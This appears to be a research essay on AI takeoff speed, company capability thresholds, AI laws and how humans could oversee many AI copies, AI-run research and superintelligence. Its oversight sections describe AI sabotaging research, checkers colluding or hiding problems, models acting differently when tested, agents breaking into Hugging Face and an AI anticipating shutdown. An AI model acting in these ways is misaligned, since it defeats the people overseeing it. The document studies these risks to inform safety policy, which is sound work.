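In a slow takeoff, competitors would seem to have time to keep any one developer from dominating the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to do so. He accepted Christiano's description of a slow takeoff as the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. His argument had four steps:

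1. In the industrial era, a country that was 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.
2. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of three years to about four months is worth as much.
3. Technology projects often have leads of that length.
4. The leading project could keep its lead by using everyone else's public discoveries while hiding its own.

To support the first step, Kokotajlo imagined moving the Germany of 1939 back to 1910 and gave it about a 90% chance of defeating the entire world. On the fourth step, he noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project but still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

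Kokotajlo later explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a mistake in the fourth step by confusing a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 36 secret discoveries and its rival makes one discovery a month, so the rival is three years behind. If public AI tools then make everyone ten times as productive, the rival can make the same 36 discoveries in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 360 secret discoveries.

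A leader that made all its own discoveries and kept them secret could still hold its lead. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. Public discoveries shrink an AI developer's lead in the same way. If progress were ten times faster, a three-year lead would be enough for domination, but the leader's original three-year lead would have shrunk to about four months.

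The correction removes Kokotajlo's main argument but doesn't rule out his conclusion. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of an advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but thought this much less plausible for a company. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't need to fight its government if it could gain control of it, for instance through AI-assisted lobbying.

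Amodei's figures for today's leads give a rough idea of how much speed matters. If the leading US companies stayed six to twelve months ahead of China while technology advanced at ten times its industrial-era pace, their lead would be equivalent to 5 to 10 years, well short of Kokotajlo's 30. At 100 times the industrial-era pace, it would be equivalent to 50 to 100 years. This assumes that the lead doesn't shrink and that better AI quickly produces better weapons, and either assumption could be wrong.

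### Sudden jumps and the starting date

Developers would lack experience with intermediate systems mainly because of sudden jumps in capability, which can happen even in a slow takeoff. In a ten-year takeoff with a single large jump, they might spend nine years studying systems that reveal little about the one that arrives in the tenth. In a smooth one-year takeoff, they would see a series of increasingly capable systems but have only weeks to study each one.

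However, a faster takeoff can produce jumps in capability between models if companies don't change how often they release them. Ord warns that larger gains between releases would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful AI does. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company that released a model every three months would advance by two and a half years of progress at today's pace with each release. More frequent releases would make the jumps smaller but leave less time to test each model.

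When takeoff starts is a separate question from how fast it goes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that AI could reach the human level soon and still improve gradually afterwards. A later start would give governments more time to write laws and build vaccine factories, and researchers more time to study alignment. But some safety work requires experiments on very capable AI, so a month during takeoff may be more useful than a month before it.

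An early start might also make takeoff slower. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff, partly because there would be less spare computing power for a newly capable AI to use. This argument has weakened as companies have bought more chips, because one company may already have enough to run millions of AIs doing research.

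Bostrom likewise treats the date separately from the speed near the dangerous point. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to develop human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His model counts only people alive today and assumes that a safe superintelligence could largely stop ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting would mean many deaths that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. The model favours a short wait if safety progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The answer changes if future generations count too, since extinction would prevent them from existing. In 2003, Bostrom found that, on that view, even very long delays could be worthwhile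 if they made extinction less likely.

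## How developers and lawmakers set capability thresholds

Bostrom's plan to hurry to human-level AI and then pause works only if someone recognises when to pause. A company that waits until that point to decide will be under pressure from customers, investors and rivals to keep going. Several developers and governments have therefore tried to set capability thresholds in advance.

### What a usable threshold needs

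Suppose a town floods when its river reaches five metres, and the town sounds a siren at four. The siren is useful for four reasons:

1. People can measure the height of the water.
2. The height is closely linked to the harm.
3. The extra metre leaves a margin for a faulty gauge and for the time people need to leave.
4. Everyone knows what to do when the siren sounds.

AI thresholds rarely have all four features. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, sets one threshold at AI that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The link to harm is clear, and so is the response, which includes filters on the model's answers and tighter security. But developers can't run the full test, which would mean letting students try to make a weapon, so they have to rely on partial tests. Anthropic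 admits that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed its thresholds.

Developers and lawmakers can set a threshold for the ability of an AI system, the speed of AI progress or the amount of computing used in training. Ability is the most directly related to harm, but a developer can only test it once a model exists. Speed can reveal the start of a takeoff even if no single model seems alarming, but measuring it takes months of data.

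Compute is the easiest of these to measure, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But compute is only loosely related to harm, and the relationship weakens as software improves. If software efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today can be matched in about two years by one that takes only 10²⁵ (3^2.1 ≈ 10). A fixed compute threshold would then miss a model as capable as the ones it was meant to catch.

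### What three companies measure and do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI that automates AI research. The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| Threshold | Ability | Speed | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical AI development, alignment tests and published risk reports |
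| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | None | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

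Doubling the pace of progress is enough to reach Anthropic's threshold but falls well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. Anthropic's threshold therefore gives an earlier warning, but OpenAI promised a much stronger response. Google DeepMind's threshold uses the word "substantially" instead of a number, which leaves more room for judgement.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to less, and it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are much stricter; for example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even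 its own chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone.

The company's reason is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has or will soon have a model beyond the threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company may never have such evidence. OpenAI likewise reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

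### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

Anthropic's speed test has two parts. First, the company must "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the pace it would see without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI helped much. Second, automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

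Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient to achieve that gain in one year (81 ÷ 3).

In its August risk report, covering the period up to July 15, Anthropic judged that it had not met this test. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. One difficulty was that its clearest tests had become too easy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these tests no longer registered gains in ability.

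The measures that still worked could give very different impressions of the same model. Anthropic was using a model called Model 2 internally and, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), did not plan to release it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, Anthropic's general capability index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well AI could replace the company's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. He guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and did not give it many general skills. If so, a threshold based on the general index would have missed the gain that mattered most for a takeoff.

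METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so a company can cross it while the danger is still low.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. METR criticised how Anthropic presented a close call, but did not conclude that its answer was wrong. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have told readers more than describing it as less than two.

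### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn. Zinner traces the changes through the documents the company filed before selling shares:

- On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On November 2, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
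- On November 9, it published a safety report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It said it had not relied on what it had observed from current ones.

The last two statements are compatible because a company can improve its models twice as fast without having any model that can replace its researchers. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and also thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

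On November 6, Cotra had already concluded from METR's public assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Both looked at much the same trend, but Cotra relied on past progress, while Anthropic relied on a forecast.

There is good reason to let a forecast count, because a company that waited for proof would be responding to a situation that no longer existed. The August report described the situation on July 15, and METR published its review on November 5, sixteen weeks later. In that time, a company progressing twice as fast as before would make more than seven months of progress at its old pace. Test scores lag even further behind, because a model can be tested only after the research that produced it.

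But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, because Anthropic removed them from METR's public assessment. It also hasn't said which models it expects to be faster to develop, by how much or when. The "observe or expect" wording was already in the July policy, so the August judgement also depended partly on forecasts. The public can't tell whether Anthropic changed its mind because of new evidence or because it interpreted the old evidence differently.

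The exact effect of the November statement is also unclear. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". Under the policy, it must obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but hasn't named any model that crosses it. A strict reader could argue that the duty doesn't yet apply, which would defeat the purpose of the speed test.

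### When an estimate falls on both sides of the line

Anthropic's case depended on a difference far too small to measure. Suppose a company estimates its speed-up at 1.97, with a standard error (the typical size of a measurement error) of 0.3, which is slightly less uncertainty than in METR's main public estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2.

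A threshold of 2 therefore needs a rule about how sure the company has to be. The table shows how much that rule matters.

| The company acts when | Estimate that triggers action |
|---|---|
| It is 90% sure that the true figure is above 2 | 2.38 |
| The true figure is more likely than not to be above 2 | 2.00 |
| There is a 20% chance that the true figure is above 2 | 1.75 |
| It can no longer be 90% sure that the true figure is below 2 | 1.62 |

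The right rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If acting too late is four times as bad as acting too early, the company should act once there is a 20% chance that it has crossed the line, because the expected harm from waiting then equals the expected harm from acting (20% × 4 = 80% × 1). In practice, this puts the threshold at 1.75. Mowshowitz mentions an earlier estimate of about 1.7 in Anthropic's safety report on one of its Haiku models. That estimate would already have satisfied the most cautious rule in the table.

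Anthropic says in its policy that the explanation for a doubling needs only to be plausible, but it sets no such standard for the doubling itself. In August, the company treated a central estimate just under 2 as a reason to say "not yet", which is close to the second rule. A cautious rule is easier to defend, at least when the response is as mild as Anthropic's, because the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Preparing a few months early mostly takes money and time, while preparing a few months late could leave a company with much more capable AI and inadequate security. If the response were a complete halt, a false alarm would do far more harm and the company would have a reason to demand better evidence.

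Companies may also move a threshold as they approach it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon previously covered AI that could "significantly help" people make them, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new definition.

Developers can have good reasons to rewrite a threshold, since they learn more about a danger as they study it. Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing one. He thinks companies have mostly made good decisions so far. But he would rather they honoured thresholds even when it seemed unnecessary, because a company in a hurry to release a model will tend to find reasons why a threshold shouldn't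 count.

### What the law requires

GovAI says that company policies served as a foundation for the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Broadly, all three laws use compute to determine which developers need the most supervision, and leave those developers to set most of the capability thresholds.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU's Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers of such models a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it set their own measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their models haven't reached, and allow a safety margin. They also estimate when their models will reach the next level.

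The AI Act's main duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. A developer that kept a model for its own research, as Anthropic planned to do with Model 2, might avoid many of these duties. This gap would be serious if the fastest progress comes from models that the public never uses.

California's SB 53 deals with internal use more directly. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish their thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain how they manage the risk from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state, normally every three months. They may change their policies if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

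New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident instead of 15 days. Neither law sets a capability level at which a company has to stop.

Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure. Under California's law, for example, a company could describe its internal risks at length without revealing how much of its research is done by AI. They suggest that governments require companies to report standard figures for the share of research done by AI and for how quickly efficiency improves. They also want companies to report how they decide to use a research AI more widely, and any incidents involving internal systems. With the standard figures, regulators could compare companies and learn about an acceleration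 without relying on documents for investors.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter approach in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Banning precursors makes sense as a safety margin, because a ban that applied only once superintelligence existed would probably come too late. But a wider margin covers more harmless systems. Reason magazine headlined its criticism of the bill *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

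In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Such a ban would require a legal definition of self-improvement that excludes ordinary software engineering.

### Separating self-improvement from routine automation

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has started a project on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

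A threshold that counted any AI contribution to AI research would be too broad to be useful. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, so a ban on any AI contribution would stop most of the company's current work. But a ban that applied only when AI did all the research would let a company automate 99% of it, by which time progress might already be extremely fast.

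There is no obvious place to draw a line between those extremes. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development largely on its own in March 2026, with only broad human supervision, and 26% by August. No known danger begins at 10% or 20%, though either would have been easy to state as a threshold. If the share kept growing at that rate, a regulator who took six months to review a threshold could find that companies had already passed it.

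Jackson's word "configurations" suggests looking at how a company uses a model as well as what the model can do. Suppose that at one company, a model proposes changes to a training program and an engineer reviews each one before using it. At another, the same model chooses the changes, trains its successor and puts the successor in charge of the next round. The model would score the same on every test at both companies, but only the second would have a loop that could run without people. A rule could therefore require human approval before a new model takes over designing the next one. This is easier to check than whether a system is "self-improving", although approval means little if the person giving it doesn't understand the change.

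### Dangers that depend on numbers, access or speed

Testing one copy of a model can greatly understate the danger from many copies. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking into a network on each attempt. In a hundred trials it would probably fail every time, and the developer might conclude that the agent was below the threshold. But if 1,200 copies each made one independent attempt, the chance of at least one success would be about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). The true figure could be much lower because copies share the same weaknesses, so their attempts wouldn't be fully independent, but copies that exchanged information could do better than independent ones.

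The roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had been taking tests that each was supposed to complete alone. Even accurate scores for each agent would have been a poor guide to what they could do together. A better test would let many copies cooperate inside a secure environment, with as much computing power as they would have in real use. Compute thresholds in law have a similar limitation, because they count the operations used to train a model but not how many copies the company then runs.

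One threshold in Anthropic's policy depends partly on what a model can access. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that made a later catastrophe more likely. Such systems need only a "moderate" capacity to act independently and deceive people. A model could therefore cross this threshold without becoming more capable, if someone gave it permission to change the company's training data. Developers would have to check the threshold whenever they gave a model new permissions, not just when they trained a new one.

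A threshold that describes only the end of a process, such as full automation of research, makes it easy to overlook acceleration along the way. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but objected that the argument left out how much AI could accelerate research before fully automating it. A company whose AI does 90% of the research work might progress several times as fast as before and still be below a threshold for full automation.

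Anthropic's speed test addresses this problem, but it can't replace tests of ability. A company could double its pace of progress while its models were still fairly harmless, or return to a normal pace after building a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It could also keep its models and pace the same while giving ten times as many copies access to its most sensitive systems. A developer that wants warning of all these dangers needs separate thresholds for what its AI can do, how fast it is improving, how many copies are running and what they can access.

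## What oversight each case requires

People can supervise a warehouse robot by standing next to it, which is impossible with a million copies of an AI. The table compares four cases, from the single robot to a superintelligence with its own resources. The times are approximate.

| Case | Who must watch | How quickly they must act | What they can still switch off | Whether they can undo a failure |
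|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human-level AI in one body | Its owner, the people around it and safety regulators | Seconds for an accident, days for theft or spying | The whole AI | Mostly, apart from deaths, injuries and leaked secrets |
| Many human-level copies | The developer and the companies whose computers the copies use | Minutes to hours | Every copy on computers they control | Partly, because stolen data and escaped copies may be out of reach |
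| AI doing most AI research | The developer's researchers, outside evaluators and governments | Days or weeks, before each new model joins the research | Training runs, experiments and the models doing the research | Yes, if they find the fault and still have an earlier model they can trust |
| Superintelligence with its own resources | Developers and governments, before it has those resources | In advance | Possibly nothing that matters | Probably not |

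### Why ordinary rules go far with a single robot

If the warehouse robot drops a crate on someone, people can see what happened, which machine did it and which company made it. Product safety rules work well under these conditions. A regulator can require tests before sale, and if one robot proves faulty, the manufacturer can recall the rest. Some people may get hurt first, but everyone else can still learn from the mistake.

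Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives the manufacturer a reason to prevent accidents that regulators didn't anticipate. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of causing an injury that would cost the manufacturer $5 million. The expected cost is $100,000 (2% × $5 million), so the manufacturer saves money on average by fitting a $50,000 sensor that prevents the injury.

This incentive weakens when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for. A company worth $500 billion that did $10 trillion of damage could pay for at most a twentieth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with AI legislation. Amodei also holds that liability alone can't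 ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because the companies' incentives differ from the public's.

A robot's off switch is useful even to someone who doesn't know why the robot is misbehaving. If all the robot's software runs inside its body, cutting the power stops the AI completely. But the switch doesn't help if nobody notices the misbehavior, so the owner of a robot that handles customers' addresses also needs a record of what it sends and to whom.

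### Supervising many copies

Operators need a way to stop some copies and leave the others running, because switching off one copy out of ten thousand achieves very little and switching off all of them may do a lot of damage. If the copies keep the books of ten thousand firms, for example, an operator who has seen one suspicious payment will hesitate to stop every firm's payroll. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for AI research, where companies and data-centre operators would agree beforehand on how to pause particular jobs.

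Someone also has to look at the copies together. If one copy sends $900 to an unfamiliar account, it may be paying an ordinary bill, so a supervisor who judges each payment separately will see nothing wrong when 1,000 copies do the same in one afternoon and send $900,000 in total. Customers can see only their own copies, so the developer and the companies that rent out the computers are in the best position to notice the pattern.

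The developer cannot shut down a copy once it is running on a stranger's computer, so security matters much more here than for the robot, which a thief would have to carry out of the building.

### Human review at machine speed

If AI did as much research as a million people, and checking a piece of work took a tenth as long as doing it, checking everything would take 100,000 qualified people. The leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers. If 5,000 of them reviewed full time, they could check 5% of the work.

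Reading a random 5% of steps can be enough to catch sabotage that takes many steps. If an act of sabotage took 50 steps, and a reviewer would find any one of them suspicious, the reviewers would have about a 92% chance of reading at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If it took a single step, they would have a 5% chance. In either case, they might read the step only after it had done its damage.

A company could avoid the delay by making the AI wait for approval, but the AI would then lose most of its speed. An AI that takes an hour to run an experiment and then waits a day for permission to run the next works at one twenty-fifth of its possible pace. A company in a race would be tempted to drop the rule, or to approve everything without reading it. It seems more realistic to require approval only for a few large decisions, such as starting a major training run or giving a model access to new systems.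 People would have time to think about those, although they might have to rely on an AI's summary of work they hadn't read.

### Using AI to check AI

An AI checker can read all the work as fast as other AIs produce it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) adds that AI leaves extensive records of how it reached its results, which makes it easier to audit than a person. A company can also monitor an AI continuously, which human employees would not accept.

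False alarms can overwhelm the people who review them. If AI takes ten million actions a day and the checker wrongly flags one harmless action in a thousand, it raises 10,000 false alarms a day. If each person can review 100 a day, the company needs 100 people just to dismiss them. A less sensitive checker would reduce their work but miss more real problems.

Adding a second checker may help less than a company expects. If each checker misses 10% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1% (10% × 10%). But if both are copies of the same model, they may miss the same 10%. A checker could also share the goals of the AI it checks, and so might not report the problems it finds.

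A checker that is weaker than the AI it supervises may not understand the work. If the checker is equally capable, people have to decide whether to trust it, which is much the same problem they started with. Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved challenge, and say that recent models have become harder to oversee. Human reviewers alone would miss nearly everything, so AI checkers are still worth using, but they are better suited to finding ordinary errors than to ruling out deliberate deception by a more capable system.

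### Measuring how much research AI does

When AI does most AI research, a company can lose track of its own work even if no single incident alerts it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues call this danger an *oversight gap*, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. They define oversight as both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it.

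Suppose 1,000 research decisions a week need a careful review and 600 get one, so the gap is 400. If AI doubles the number of decisions and better tools let the staff review twice as many, they review 1,200 out of 2,000, and the gap grows to 800.

Automation could also narrow the gap by freeing researchers from routine coding, and it might make fewer errors than people do. But researchers may lose their expertise, and the company may decide it needs fewer of them. Each decision also matters more if the next model is a bigger step than the last.

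To find out which effects are winning, Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Question | Measures |
|---|---|
| How good is AI at research? | Tests on research tasks; comparisons of AI alone, people alone and the two together |
| How much of the research does it do? | Staff surveys; AI's role in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; what the company uses its compute for; compute's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval |
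| How fast is AI improving? | Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score |
| Is oversight keeping up? | Trials in which an AI has instructions to sabotage research; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work, sorted by how closely people reviewed it; real attempts by AI to subvert research |

None of these indicators is reliable alone. If a company keeps spending $1 billion on research staff but raises its research compute spending from $1 billion to $4 billion, compute's share rises from 50% to 80%. AI may have taken over work from people, or the company may have run bigger experiments. If researchers also report spending less time on experiments and more on reviewing AI's work, automation becomes the more likely explanation.

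The defect measure comes closest to measuring the oversight gap. If closely reviewed code has a fault in 1% of cases and lightly reviewed code in 6%, the light review is probably missing faults, provided the two kinds of code are otherwise similar. A company can collect this figure only if it labels which code AI wrote and who checked it. Tests for misaligned behaviour are easier to run but less reliable, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

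Companies would collect most of the data and could begin with permission lists, researchers' time and AI's role in big decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals, because some figures are commercially sensitive. Outside groups can already estimate researcher numbers and compute use from public sources. They also recommend comparing AI's contributions to safety research and to capability research, which would show whether safety work is falling behind.

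*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that no value of these measures marks the point at which automation becomes excessive, and that counting defects reveals a loss of attention only after it has happened. The criticism is fair, but it applies to nearly every threshold that companies use now. A government with two years of figures could at least choose a limit with some idea of what was normal.

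A company that finds a fault can go back to an earlier model, but it loses more work with every generation built since then. If it starts using a new model every two months and takes six months to discover that one of them has been tampering with its successors' training, it has to discard about three generations of models and the research they did. It also has to know when the tampering began, so it needs records that the AI couldn't alter.

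### What people would have to do beforehand

In the other three cases, people can often respond after they see a problem. A superintelligence with money, computers in several countries and people working for it could anticipate their response and prepare for it. Governments might still try to shut down every large data centre, but they would have to agree within hours, and the shutdown would also disable banks, hospitals and much of their own communications. They would therefore have to rely mostly on measures they had arranged earlier, such as emergency systems that work without the internet. The best time to act is while the AI still runs only on computers its developer controls, because an off switch may work then.

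Governments act slowly even when nobody is trying to outwit them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to greet another tree. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare policies in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. They have three priorities.

The first is to see what is happening inside AI companies. Besides standard reporting, they suggest that independent evaluators test a model before a company uses it internally, or that auditors work inside the company full-time. They compare this to nuclear power and banking in the United States, where federal regulators supervise companies closely. They would apply the strictest rules to the companies whose AI is best at AI research. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people,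 experiments and running AI researchers, because economists need those figures to estimate whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

Governments also need ways to slow AI research down. They could require adequate monitoring before a company expands its automated research, limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or require companies to run some research systems on isolated networks. Chan and colleagues want work to begin on ways to check whether companies and countries are keeping to an agreement, since nobody will slow down for long on trust alone. Countries could share incident reports and run war games that simulate an intelligence explosion. Governments could also use prizes, tax incentives and grants of compute to direct AI towards safety research and neglected diseases.

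The third priority is to prepare society for very rapid change. This includes emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and AI tools to help officials work faster. Chan and colleagues also want limits on governments' own use of AI, and AI for citizens that is good enough to detect and challenge abuses. Many of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress slowed tomorrow. Limits on research are harder to justify in advance, because their drawbacks begin on the first day.

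### The White House accord

The companies' main commitments in the United States so far are voluntary. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general because President Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the companies agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by company boards. It also reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

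The accord now has deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

Auditors are most useful in the third case, where much of the danger is inside the company. But a company that hires its own auditor can choose a lenient one, a familiar problem in financial auditing. And if AI is improving at twice its old pace, an auditor who visits every three months will find six months' worth of progress each time. Evaluators who work inside the company would avoid this delay. Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

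### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym quotes him as saying the main aim was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

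Anthropic also promised an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, to slow AI's improvement of AI and keep it from running out of control.

Other companies have slowed down too, though usually in response to events. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after the Hugging Face break-in. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and serious preventive controls.

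### Why six weeks became two or three days

Amodei called the delay very substantial. Lifland reports that when the AI Futures Project added the delay to its forecasting model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only two to three days later. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is that Anthropic's research doesn't stop in the meantime. Its staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, and the new model can use whatever they find when its training begins in January. The company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given its researchers during those six weeks. To illustrate with a much simpler calculation than the forecasters' model, suppose the new model would have made research 6% faster. The work done in those 42 days would then have taken about 39.6 days with its help (42 ÷ 1.06), so the delay sets research back by about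 two and a half days.

Forecasters have modelled stronger measures in the same way:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI and 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | 126 days for superintelligence |
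| 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |
| Cap of 15% on the share of compute for capability research | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

The superintelligence figures are from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which gives the same explanation, that research continues with the best model already in use, and that model is only slightly behind the new one. Waiting periods delay superintelligence more than a single late start does because they apply to each new model. The compute cap, from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), causes the longest delay because it limits the research itself.

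All these estimates rest on work by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The ranking seems more trustworthy than the numbers. If the project's model overstates how well research can continue without the newest AI, every measure based on waiting will look weaker than it is.

The delay was still useful despite the small figure, because it gave Anthropic six weeks to work on security and alignment, as the company wanted. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the late start. But if the aim is to give governments more time, two or three days is almost nothing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is just as dismissive of the 14-day wait, comparing Anthropic to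 someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour who offers to slow down to 85.

### When to slow down

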